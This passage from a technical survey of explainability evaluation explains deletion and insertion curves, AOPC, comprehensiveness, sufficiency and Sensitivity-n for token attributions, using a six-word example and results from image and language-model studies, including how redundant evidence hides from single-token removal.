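| never, dull, moving, great, superb, film | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.667 |
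| film, superb, great, moving, dull, never (the reverse) | 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| never, dull, moving, film, great, superb | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 |
| average over all 720 orders | 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.5, 0.33, 0.17, 0 | 0.583 |

In the first row, deleting *never* lowers the output by the whole 0.4 that its phrase contributes, so deleting *dull* next doesn't change the output. Deleting *great* doesn't change it either. *Superb* has the same removal effect of 0 as *great*, but deleting it lowers the output by 0.4 because *great* has already been deleted.

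The third row uses the same scores but breaks the tie differently. *Film* is now deleted before *great* and *superb*, which moves the drop for *superb* from step 5 to step 6. That drop's weight falls from 2/6 to 1/6, so the AOPC falls by 0.4 × 1/6, from 0.667 to 0.60. Reversing this new order gives 0.567, so the gap between the two directions shrinks from 0.167 to 0.033. Averaging over all ways of breaking the tie gives a comprehensiveness of 0.622, which is fairer than either 0.60 or 0.667.

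Exact ties are probably rare in real models, but near-ties are not, and small numerical differences determine their order. Publishing the tie-breaking rule takes almost no effort, and a repeat run with shuffled ties shows whether the rule affects the curves.

The last row is the random-order control. The output goes from the same starting value to the same final value in any order, so an AOPC well above zero doesn't by itself show that an order is good. Here random removal scores 0.583 on average, so the removal-effect order is only 0.083 ahead, or 0.017 with the unlucky tie-break. The control needs many orders because a single random order can easily score higher than the explanation. For instance, the order *never, great, superb, moving, dull, film* scores 0.767.

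### From image regions to ERASER

The procedure comes from image classification. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) divided images into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced them with random colours, starting with the squares an explanation ranked highest. They called this region perturbation and introduced the AOPC to summarise it. On three sets of 5,040 images, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, gave the largest areas. On one of the three sets, a gradient-based explanation did worse than a random order. Without the random control, it would have looked like only a somewhat weaker explanation.

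Samek and colleagues also defined least-important-first removal (LeRF) and the area between its curve and the most-important-first (MoRF) curve, which is the average of the LeRF output minus the MoRF output. Over the same steps, this area equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They used it to compare ways of removing information and found that blurring left the classifier too much usable information.

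In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied the test to text. Their model sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, and they deleted a word by setting its vector to zero. In posts that the model had classified correctly, they deleted the words most relevant to the true topic first. Accuracy fell faster when they ranked words by LRP than by a gradient-based score, and it fell slowest when they deleted words at random, averaged over ten runs.

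They then took posts that the model had classified wrongly and removed the words with the lowest scores for the true topic. Accuracy rose with LRP, because its negative scores marked words that had misled the model. The gradient scores were squared and so never negative. Their lowest values marked words with little influence instead, and removing those helped less than removing words at random. A follow-up, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), again computed the scores once, on the complete documents.

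Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) named the deletion and insertion tests in *RISE*. For deletion, they plotted the probability of the predicted class as they removed important pixels from the image, and a small area under the curve indicated a good explanation. For insertion, they plotted the same probability as they added important pixels to a heavily blurred image, and a large area indicated a good explanation.

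*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these ideas into a benchmark for text. It combines seven datasets, including film reviews, fact-checking and questions about medical trials, in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. Agreement with these passages measures plausibility, separately from faithfulness. For faithfulness, *ERASER* defines comprehensiveness as the fall in the predicted probability when the selected tokens are removed, and sufficiency as the fall when only those tokens remain. Since most explanations give scores rather than a selection, it averages each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

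On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. Attention weights scored 0.129 and 0.097. They agreed better than LIME with the passages people had marked, but their lower comprehensiveness made them less faithful by this measure. In fact-checking, attention was barely better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.037 against 0.034) and equal to them on sufficiency (0.122). On pairs of short sentences, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores.

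### Insertion is deletion in reverse

Deletion and insertion can each go from most to least important token or the reverse, but these four procedures give only two distinct curves if they all use the same empty input. Inserting the top *k* of *n* tokens into an empty text gives the same input as removing the other *n* − *k* tokens from the full text. Most-important-first insertion therefore produces the same inputs as least-important-first deletion, in reverse order, and the same holds for least-important-first insertion and most-important-first deletion.

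In the six-word example, inserting *never, dull, moving, great, superb, film* in that order gives 0, 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1, 1, 1. These are the values in the second row of the table above in reverse, so running both would add no information.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, state this correspondence and conclude that the two area scores are equal when the test runs through every feature. This is very nearly right for their formulas, but their sums start at step 1, so the deletion score includes the empty input and leaves out the full one, while the insertion score does the opposite. The scores therefore differ by (*f*(*N*) − *f*(∅))/*n*. This difference is negligible for an image with thousands of pixels, but for six words it is 0.167, with average outputs of 0.50 for deletion and 0.667 for insertion. The scores are equal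 if each sum includes both the empty and the full input.

The correspondence no longer holds when the two tests use different empty inputs, as in *RISE*. Petsiuk and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred image because the classifier might mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. They deleted pixels to a constant colour because the classifier could still recognise small blurred regions from their surroundings. Each choice is reasonable, but a disagreement between the two scores may then come from the different backgrounds. The same could happen with text if one test deleted words and the other inserted them among mask tokens. Randomly drawn substitutes also cause this problem unless both tests reuse the same draws.

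Deletion and insertion also test different texts when the curves stop early. Removing the bottom 20% of tokens leaves nearly complete texts, while inserting the top 20% gives only fragments. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for images because it starts near the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. It also reports that sharply focused explanations do better at deletion and more spread-out ones at insertion. The argument for deletion is strongest when the curves stop early, because complete curves cover the whole range in both directions. Even in complete curves, though, a good ranking causes most of the change near the full image in deletion and near the black one in insertion.

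Re-ranking after each step is another exception, because a search that starts from the full text and one that starts from nothing can produce different orders. Smoothing is also an exception. *Tracing the Evidence* restores tokens to the fully perturbed input, so its deletion and insertion curves share both endpoints, but it then adjusts the deletion curve so that it never rises and the insertion curve so that it never falls. Suppose the outputs with 0, 1, 2 and 3 tokens present are 0, 0.5, 0.3 and 1. The insertion rule changes the 0.3 to 0.5, while the deletion rule changes the 0.5 to 0.3.

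### Which steps count

Papers that report an AOPC often differ in the steps they average over. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which tests language models after removing some of their layers, uses evenly spaced fractions up to half of the tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes gradient-based explanations for language models, stops at a fifth of the tokens and reverses the sign, so a more negative score is better.

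| Work | Step 0, with nothing removed | Amounts removed under MoRF |
|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | counted | the first 100 regions, 15.7% of the image |
| DeYoung and colleagues | counted | 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% |
| Edin and colleagues | not counted | every token in turn |
| *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* | counted | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% |
| Sun | not counted | 1 to 5 tokens in short texts, 1 to 5% in long ones |

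Including step 0 in comprehensiveness adds a fall of zero to the sum and one more step to divide by. In the six-word example, this lowers the score from 0.667 to 0.571. It can't change which explanation of the same text scores higher, but it makes scores incomparable between papers that include step 0 and papers that don't, especially when there are few steps.

For sufficiency, step 0 is the full text under Edin and colleagues' definition, which removes tokens from the bottom, and the empty text under DeYoung and colleagues' definition, which keeps tokens from the top. Without step 0, the first definition gives 0.50 in the example and the second gives 0.333. With step 0, both give 0.429 because they average over the same seven inputs.

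The choice of fractions has a larger effect. If the curve for the six-word example stops after half of the words, *never*, *dull* and *moving* have been deleted, but *great* and *superb* have not. Comprehensiveness then doesn't reflect the redundant pair, even though the pair is worth 0.4. Stopping early does keep the inputs closer to normal text, and Sun uses small fractions of long texts partly to avoid overly sparse inputs. But the later steps are often needed to detect joint effects.

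The same percentage also covers different numbers of tokens in different texts. In ERASER, the average length ranges from 16 tokens for sentence pairs to 4,761 for medical articles. The top 1% of an average medical article is about 48 tokens, but even the top 5% of an average sentence pair is less than one token, so the result for sentence pairs depends on how the program rounds.

### The cost in model passes

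Each point on a curve takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the model on one input, so the compute needed is proportional to the number of steps, as Gevaert and colleagues note. A complete curve for a text of *n* tokens takes *n* + 1 passes, including the one on the full text. All curves share the full and the empty text, so both directions and ten random orders together take 12(*n* − 1) + 2 passes. That is 3,590 passes for a text of 300 tokens. For six tokens it is 62, and running the model on every possible subset takes only 64, so it makes sense to run every subset instead when texts are very short.

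With five fractions instead of every token, the twelve curves need 61 passes at any length, or 62 with the empty text. These counts exclude the computation needed to rank the tokens. Greedy pruning tries every remaining token at every step, which takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 passes, or 45,150 for 300 tokens. A fixed ranking also lets a computer process many points at once, since no input depends on an earlier result.

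Generating a new answer at every point takes much more computation than rescoring a fixed one. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* does this for 350 questions, at 0, 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the context tokens, and measures how closely each new answer matches the original. It then subtracts the area under the most-relevant-first (MoRF) curve from the area under the least-relevant-first (LeRF) curve. The difference should be about zero for two independent random orders, so checking this is an easy way to test the whole set-up. Measured by word overlap, it was −0.006 for the random orders and 0.323 for the best explanation.

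### An example with a large language model

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies both tests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The measured output is the probability of the correct next token. One test replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, and the other replaces all embeddings except those. For reading comprehension and film reviews, the tests zero only tokens in the passage or review, leaving the rest of the prompt intact so that the model keeps its instructions.

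The table gives the areas under the curves for some of the explanations, with the top tokens removed and with only the top tokens kept. An area of 100 presumably means the probability stayed at its original level throughout. Good explanations have a low area when the top tokens are removed and a high area when only those tokens are kept.

| Ranking | Short factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
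|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2, 22.8 | 50.6, 52.4 | 84.4, 85.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.9, 24.5 | 17.9, 79.5 | 81.3, 92.4 |
| Average attention | 6.6, 25.8 | 17.1, 89.5 | 79.9, 91.4 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 5.8, 33.9 | 17.7, 92.5 | 69.3, 99.5 |

The paper's own method, which works backwards from the answer token through the network, has the largest difference between the two numbers on every task. The other rows only make sense when compared with the random row. For film reviews, average attention keeps an area of 91.4 with only its top tokens, but random tokens keep 85.9. In reading comprehension, where the answer is usually in one place, average attention keeps 89.5, far above the 52.4 for random tokens. The paper attributes the weak results on reviews to sentiment being spread over many words.

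A random ranking should give the same area in both tests on average if the tests share an empty input and the curves are complete. In the random row, the two areas differ by less than two points for the longer texts but by 8.6 points for the short factual prompts. One possible cause is that the sums count the endpoints unequally. If each sum leaves out its starting point, the areas for a text of twelve tokens could differ by up to about eight points even if the model behaved identically in both tests.

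## Comparing removal orders to separate single and joint effects

All deletion curves for a text share both endpoints and differ only in between, as long as they use the same removal operator. Wherever one curve is lower, the tokens removed so far in that order have the larger joint effect. Suppose one ranking sorts the tokens by their individual removal effects, and its curve falls faster at first. If another ranking's curve later drops below it, the tokens removed by then in the second ranking may include some that matter little one by one but a lot as a group.

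### What follows from a crossing

An early lead by itself is expected for a removal-effect ranking. Its first token is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other ranking can beat it at the first step. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point this out when they use leave-one-out as a baseline for *ContextCite*, a method for tracing a language model's response back to sentences in its prompt.

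After the first step, the results depend on joint effects. Let *A* be the first *k* tokens in the removal-effect order and *B* the first *k* tokens in some other order. The separate removal effects in *A* add up to at least as much as those in *B*. If tokens contributed independently, each joint effect would equal the sum of the separate ones, so removing *A* would lower the output at least as much as removing *B* for every *k*.

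So if removing *B* lowers the output more, at least one of the two sums must be wrong. Either the joint effect of *B* is larger than its sum, as with redundant tokens, or the joint effect of *A* is smaller than its sum, as with complementary tokens. The argument holds only if the scores and the curves use the same output and removal operator. It also doesn't show why a sum is wrong. The cause could be saturation or the model's reaction to fragments of text, rather than the way the model combines words.

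### The crossing on a digit image

The inference comes from work on images. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explained how a small network recognised a handwritten zero from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty area in the middle of the digit, while occlusion did not. People tend to favour explanations that match their own expectations, which could bias them towards integrated gradients here, since an empty middle is a good clue that a digit is a zero. Ancona and colleagues therefore tested the two rankings by removal.

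Ancona and colleagues replaced one pixel at a time with 0, halfway between the background (−1) and the pen stroke (1), so empty pixels could be "removed" too. At first, the output changed faster when they removed pixels in the order ranked by occlusion. From about 20 of the 784 pixels onwards, it changed more with the integrated gradients ranking. They concluded that occlusion better explains the role of each feature in isolation and that integrated gradients better captures the effect of several features together. They suggest that a single pixel in the middle may hardly matter while its neighbours are intact, but that deleting several of these pixels lowers the score.

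This is a plausible reading of one image and one network, and they present it as a possibility. In the same paper, they covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and the main subject stood out only with the larger squares. That also fits the idea that parts of an image matter more in groups.

### The crossing in the six-word example

In the six-word example, we know which words belong together, so we can check what causes a crossing. The table compares the removal-effect order with an order that starts with the redundant pair.

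| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| never, dull, moving, great, superb, film | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.667 |
| great, superb, never, moving, dull, film | 1, 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 |

The second order starts behind, draws level when *superb* follows *great*, and overtakes the first order at the third removal.

After three removals, the sum of the separate effects overestimates the joint effect in the first order and underestimates it in the second. The separate effects of *never*, *dull* and *moving* add up to 1.0, but removing all three lowers the output by only 0.6. The separate effects of *great*, *superb* and *never* add up to 0.4, but removing all three lowers the output by 0.8. The second order lowers the output more partly because it includes both words of a redundant pair, and partly because the first order wastes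 a removal on the second word of a complementary pair.

Shapley values also produce a crossing. They give the same score to every word except *film*, so the second order in the table is one of 120 orders that agree with them. Averaged over all 120, the Shapley curve is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0. It is behind the removal-effect curve in the table after one removal, level after two and three, and ahead after four. Both curves have exactly the same AOPC, 0.667, so someone who compared only the areas would miss the crossing.

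An order can benefit from joint effects without starting slowly. Removing *never, great, superb, moving, dull, film* gives 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0. These values are never higher than those for the removal-effect order, and they are first lower at the third removal. So joint effects can be present even if the curves don't cross.

### From two curves to many sets of features

A deletion curve tests only one set of tokens of each size, namely those at the top of the ranking. To test their conclusion more systematically, Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-*n*, where *n* is the number of features removed together, not the length of the text. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set *A* of *n* features,

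Σ *R*ᵢ = *f*(*N*) − *f*(*N* without *A*),

where *R*ᵢ is the attribution of feature *i* and the sum runs over the features in *A*. In other words, the scores in the set must add up to its joint effect.

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. When *n* is the total number of features, Sensitivity-*n* is the same as completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies. The property is harder to satisfy for sizes in between. In the six-word example, the sum of the removal effects is 0.4 too low for *great* and *superb* and 0.4 too high for *never* and *dull*. These errors cancel over the whole text, so removal effects satisfy Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-6, but not Sensitivity-2, 3, 4 or 5.

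Ancona and colleagues proved that this is a general limitation of the five methods they compared: occlusion, integrated gradients, a version of LRP, the gradient multiplied by the input, and DeepLIFT, a fast approximation of integrated gradients. All five satisfy Sensitivity-*n* for every *n* only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case they all give the same scores.

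In a linear model, each feature contributes *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, a weight times the feature's value. Every method returns this product, and removing a set of features lowers the output by the sum of their products. For a non-linear model, the proof uses two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate removal effects. Each feature gets only one score, so if that score equals the feature's removal effect, as Sensitivity-1 requires, the two scores don't add up to the joint effect and Sensitivity-2 fails.

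For a single text, the failure may appear only in larger sets. If three words are redundant, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so a predicted effect of 0 is wrong only when all three are removed. This is why it helps to test a range of set sizes, not just pairs.

### Measuring the agreement

Since no method passes at every size, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. For an input and a value of *n*, they drew 100 random sets of *n* features. Across these sets, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the sum of a set's attributions and the change in the output after removing that set. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion. They averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset and repeated this for values of *n* from one to about 80% of the features.

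The six-word text has so few words that we can use every possible set instead of a random sample. The correlations are as follows:

| Words removed together (*n*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Removal effects | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.26 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| Shapley values | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Addition effects | −0.66 | −0.32 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

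Removal effects are perfect for single words and get steadily worse as more words are removed. With five of the six words removed, the output depends on which word is left. *Great* alone is worth 0.4, while *never* alone is worth nothing. Removal effects rank these two words in the wrong order, and addition effects rank them correctly. Shapley values are never exact, but they are the best of the three methods for sets of three words. Only one set contains all six words, so no correlation can be calculated for that size.

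Occlusion behaved similarly in experiments by Ancona and colleagues. Its correlation fell steadily as *n* grew on every task, though it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets of pixels when the model was simple. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing interactions between many features.

The measurement has two weaknesses that matter for text. First, correlation is a looser test than the definition, because it would still be 1 if a method's sums were all exactly half the true joint effects.

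Second, random sets seldom contain a particular pair of words. In a review of 200 words, a random set of ten includes both *great* and *superb* about once in 440 draws, so the chance that at least one of 100 such sets includes both is only one in five. A high correlation at small *n* therefore doesn't rule out a redundant pair. A deletion curve can reveal the pair much sooner if the ranking puts both words near the top.

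### Two models of the same film reviews

Ancona and colleagues also ran their test on text, using IMDB film reviews and two small sentiment classifiers. Both classifiers had a vocabulary of the 5,000 most frequent words, took up to 500 words per review as input and were right 87.3% of the time. One was a network with a single hidden layer. The other was an LSTM, which processes the words in order and uses internal gates that multiply signals together. The researchers removed a word by setting its embedding to zero.

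With the shallow network, all the methods gave the same results, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every *n*. Ancona and colleagues concluded that the model was close to linear, with each word contributing independently of its context. For such a model, no other ranking should do better than one based on removal effects. The methods disagreed on the LSTM. DeepLIFT in particular diverged from integrated gradients, because its rules don't handle multiplied signals properly.

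The two classifiers were equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy didn't reveal this difference. The difference also means the shallow network can't have made much use of negation, since the effect of "not" depends on the words around it. Most reviews presumably contain enough words that are informative on their own to be classified without using negation.

### Crossing curves for text

In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) explained BERT's predictions on business reviews from Yelp. They removed the top 1 to 10 tokens from reviews of about 30 tokens, and the top 2 to 80 from reviews of about 120. Occlusion was better at finding a small set of influential tokens, but integrated gradients gradually overtook it as the researchers removed more tokens. They inferred that integrated gradients may be better at identifying a larger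 set of relevant tokens.

They found the same pattern with a different test, which adds noise to the embeddings of the selected tokens and measures how little noise is enough to change the prediction. (They call this measure sensitivity, but it is unrelated to Sensitivity-*n*.) Occlusion again did best with small sets, but one of their own methods overtook it with larger ones. That method moves all the embeddings in several small steps that lower the model's confidence, then ranks tokens by how far their embeddings have moved. Because this test leaves all the words in place, a crossing can't result from missing words.

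The averages don't show the crossing. Across all the Yelp reviews, occlusion had a comprehensiveness of 0.480, compared with 0.417 for integrated gradients and 0.166 for random scores. From these numbers alone, one would conclude that occlusion was better.

The evidence for joint effects is still indirect. Each curve is an average over many reviews, so occlusion may be better for reviews with one decisive word and integrated gradients for reviews with many weaker cues. Yin and colleagues did not check whether the tokens that integrated gradients added had a larger effect together than separately.

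They do describe one case where removal hides a dependence. In a review that BERT classified as negative, the words "not" and "hold" together determine the sentiment, yet comprehensiveness ranks "hold" as less important than "will". Removing important tokens can break their interaction with the rest of the text, which makes the remaining words look less important than they are. The same happens to *dull* in the six-word example. A ranking that correctly puts both halves of a phrase at the top gains nothing from removing the second half, so its curve flattens and another ranking's curve can catch up.

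### What a threshold on single removals can establish

Some tests count a token as relevant if removing it changes the output by more than a set amount, instead of comparing whole rankings. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) used such a threshold to find words that any good explanation should rank highly. Their model predicts ratings for the appearance, aroma and palate of beers from written reviews. One part of the model selects some of the words, and another predicts the rating from those words alone.

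Unselected words could still influence the rating indirectly, by affecting which words the model selects. Camburu and colleagues therefore kept only reviews where the model, given just the selected words, selected all of them again, so that the unselected words contributed nothing. They then removed each selected word in turn and counted it as clearly relevant if the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at least 0.1.

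A word that passes this threshold is relevant, but Camburu and colleagues stress that a word that fails may be relevant too, because it may be essential in combination with others. They therefore put words that fail in a "don't know" category, and count an explanation as wrong only if it ranks a word with no influence first or above a clearly relevant word. Even by this cautious test, LIME ranked a word with no influence first in 14.8% of cases in the aroma reviews, and SHAP did so in 4.2%.

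Of the reviews that remained after the first filter, 73% for appearance, 58% for aroma and 67% for palate had no selected word that counted as clearly relevant. Redundancy is one possible reason, since a reviewer who likes a beer will often praise it more than once. But the same result would occur if a dozen words each contributed 0.05 independently, or if the rating was close to what the model predicts without any words. Telling these cases apart would require removing the words together.

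Passing the threshold doesn't show that a word contributes by itself, either. In the six-word example, *never*, *dull* and *moving* all pass a threshold of 0.1, but only *moving* contributes by itself.

Camburu and colleagues also give an example in which a word that fails the threshold serves as a backup. An invented model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", so the score is 0.9.

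| Word | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.2 | 0.417 |
| nice | 0 | 0.367 |
| very | 0.2 | 0.116 |

Camburu and colleagues use the example to distinguish two aims of an explanation. One is to name the words the model relied on for this text, which are "very" and "good". The other is to average each word's effect over many shortened versions of the text, as Shapley values do. This gives "nice" a high score because the model would rely on it if those words were missing.

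Removal curves can favor orders that remove backup words early. Removing the words in order of their removal effects (*good, very, nice*) gives scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0, while the Shapley order (*good, nice, very*) gives 0.9, 0.7, 0, 0. The Shapley order does better because it removes the backup, "nice", sooner, even though the model never used "nice" for the full review.

### Later tests on language models

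Experiments on larger language models have since provided more evidence that removing one token at a time misses some of what matters. The clearest evidence comes from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), which audits language models that return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Delaunay gave the models medical notes containing code words such as "saffron" and told them to classify a note as urgent if certain code words were present. Some rules required at least one of two or three words, and others required both of two words. Because the rules are known, we also know which words a good explanation should rank highest.

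When both words were necessary, 96% to 97% of the top-ranked words from leave-one-out, LIME and two Shapley-based methods were code words. When either of two words was enough, this share fell to 64% for leave-one-out and 74% for LIME, but stayed at 97% to 99% for the Shapley-based methods. With three interchangeable words, it was 66% for leave-one-out and only 49% for LIME. Single removals therefore missed redundant words but found complementary ones, as in the six-word example. The two Shapley-based methods did about equally well, although one used probabilities and the other used log-odds, so their advantage seems to come from removing words in groups rather than from the choice of scale.

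Delaunay also plotted deletion curves for one of the smaller models on 100 ordinary inputs. LIME and the Shapley-based methods scored better on average than leave-one-out, but Delaunay didn't examine where the curves crossed or plot any for the planted rules.

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, found a similar division with models of the same kind. They trained a fast method that uses the model's attention to predict leave-one-out scores for sentences and other passages. On questions where removing one passage could change the prediction substantially, leave-one-out did about as well as the new method. It did worse than the new method on other questions, including those with duplicate evidence. However, they judged the rankings by how well they matched passages that people had marked, which measures plausibility. The model could also answer some of the other questions without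 the document, and a faithful explanation might have nothing to highlight in those cases.

The experiments with *ContextCite* are closer to the original comparison. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the top one, three or five sentences of the prompt and measured how much less likely the response became for two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Their method works much like LIME, but removes random sets of sentences. With only 32 sets, it matched or beat the other methods, including leave-one-out. No method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed, so any advantage over it on this measure must have come from removing three or five. This fits the inference from crossing curves, but they don't report which sentences were responsible or whether those sentences formed groups.

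They also ran a test much like Sensitivity-*n*. They left out random sets of sentences, added up the scores of those that remained, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the probability of the original response. Because they drew the sets uniformly from all possible ones, a typical set contained about half of the sentences. Their scores did well, so an additive formula was often a good approximation. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Whole sentences may well be more independent of each other than words are.

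Other comparisons report mainly summary scores. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) includes perturbation curves for models that write summaries and answer questions. On one question-answering task, leave-one-out and a Shapley-based method both scored 59.9, but their curves may still differ, as in the six-word example. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to six language models, but with only seven prompts. It also uses infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the change in the output when the input changes at random.

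None of these later tests isolates the crossing of the curves. To do that, researchers would need texts whose redundant and complementary words are known. They could then plot a curve for each ranking and check whether one overtakes the other just as the last word of a redundant group is removed. Delaunay's planted rules would be a suitable starting point.

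## Testing for redundant evidence

Texts often make the same point more than once. A reviewer who likes a film says so in several ways, and a company report gives its profit in a chart, in the text and in the summary. If a model can get the information from any one of these places, each has a removal effect of zero.

If a text contains five copies of the same evidence, removing even four of them may not change the model's output. Words are copies if the model treats them as interchangeable, so different words such as *great* and *superb* can be copies, and identical words may not be if they refer to different things.

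*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives a rule for separating passages that a model relied on from passages whose content it already knew from training. The rule calculates each passage's removal effect and treats negative effects as zero. If no effect is positive, it labels every passage as already known. Two identical passages could therefore get that label even if the model had learned the fact only from the prompt.

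### Measuring again after each removal

The simplest test is to remove one token and measure the removal effects of the others again. In the six-word example, this gives:

| Word | Removal effect in the full text | After removing *great* | After removing *never* |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | – | 0 |
| superb | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| never | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| dull | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| moving | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
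| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of removing *superb* rises from 0 to 0.4 once *great* is gone, which marks the two as redundant. The effect of removing *dull* falls from 0.4 to 0 once *never* is gone, which marks those two as complementary. The effect of removing *moving* stays the same throughout. The order of removal within a pair doesn't matter, because the change always equals the effect of removing both words together minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

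After one token is removed from a text of *n* tokens, testing it with each of the others takes *n* − 1 more runs of the model. Checking every pair in a text of 300 tokens would take 44,850 runs, so it is better to start with likely candidates. Good candidates have a large addition effect and a small removal effect, as *great* and *superb* do.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that the effect of removing a word from a real model's input can change sharply as other words are removed. Their model answered questions about a paragraph, such as "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" They repeatedly removed the least important word from the question and measured the importance of the remaining words again. "Advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the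 third.

Although "advertisement" loses importance as *dull* did, the cause must be different. Removing *never* alone has a large effect, whereas the word removed before "advertisement" lost its importance had the smallest effect of any word. If both removals reduced confidence only slightly, the model was more confident without both words than without "advertisement" alone. The other word may have pushed the model toward a different answer once "advertisement" was missing. It is therefore worth recording the model's outputs as well as the changes in rank.

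### When no single removal has an effect

One can repeat the procedure, each time removing the word with the largest current effect. In the six-word example, removing *never* first lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.6, and removing *moving* next lowers it to 0.4. This leaves *great superb dull film*, where removing any single word has no effect.

A program that stops at this point would mark only *never* and *moving* as important, but removing *great* and *superb* together lowers the score from 0.4 to 0. Comparing the output with that of the empty text reveals the mistake, because the remaining words must account for the difference of 0.4.

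Continuing past the zeros also works, because the program eventually removes *great* or *superb* and the other word's effect then rises to 0.4. With a third synonym, it would have to remove two of them before the last one had any effect. In a long text, this may happen only when little else is left, and the model's output for such a fragment is harder to interpret.

### Removing all the copies at once

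An analyst who already suspects that certain tokens are copies needs only one more run to remove them together, but finding the copies is hard. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found copies in long documents with charts and tables. In one document, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark lists only the chart on page 7 as evidence.

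Long documents often repeat the facts needed to answer a question. In a test sample of 154 questions about such documents, 19.5% had at least one exact restatement of a required fact outside the listed evidence. A language model made these annotations, and two human reviewers who checked some of them found that it had missed copies. Correcting for the missed copies raises the estimate to about 30%. Across the study's two samples, 54% of the questions about financial reports had copies, compared with only 4% of those about tutorial slides.

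Yuan and colleagues then covered either the listed evidence or every known copy with grey boxes and asked four models the questions again. For the one model that read plain text, they replaced the passages with a placeholder. Each input had six pages and included a copy of the fact if one existed. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Facts with copies: listed evidence masked | Facts with copies: all copies masked | Facts without copies: listed evidence masked |
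|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For 41% to 56% of the facts with copies, the answer stayed the same when the listed evidence was masked but changed when every copy was masked. In these cases, the model depended on the fact but not on the listed copy of it. Masking random lines of the same area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the result. Each model answered only 25 to 32 of these questions correctly before masking, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large in all four models.

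The difference matters because some systems mask the passage that a model cites and withhold the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the listed evidence, such a system would withhold 86% of the model's correct answers about facts with copies.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to find the copies automatically. A model first wrote down the fact and its key words or numbers. The program then searched for other passages that might contain the fact, and the model checked whether each one stated it on its own. Masking the passages that passed this check reduced survival to 32–38%, which closed 78% of the gap to masking all the annotated copies.

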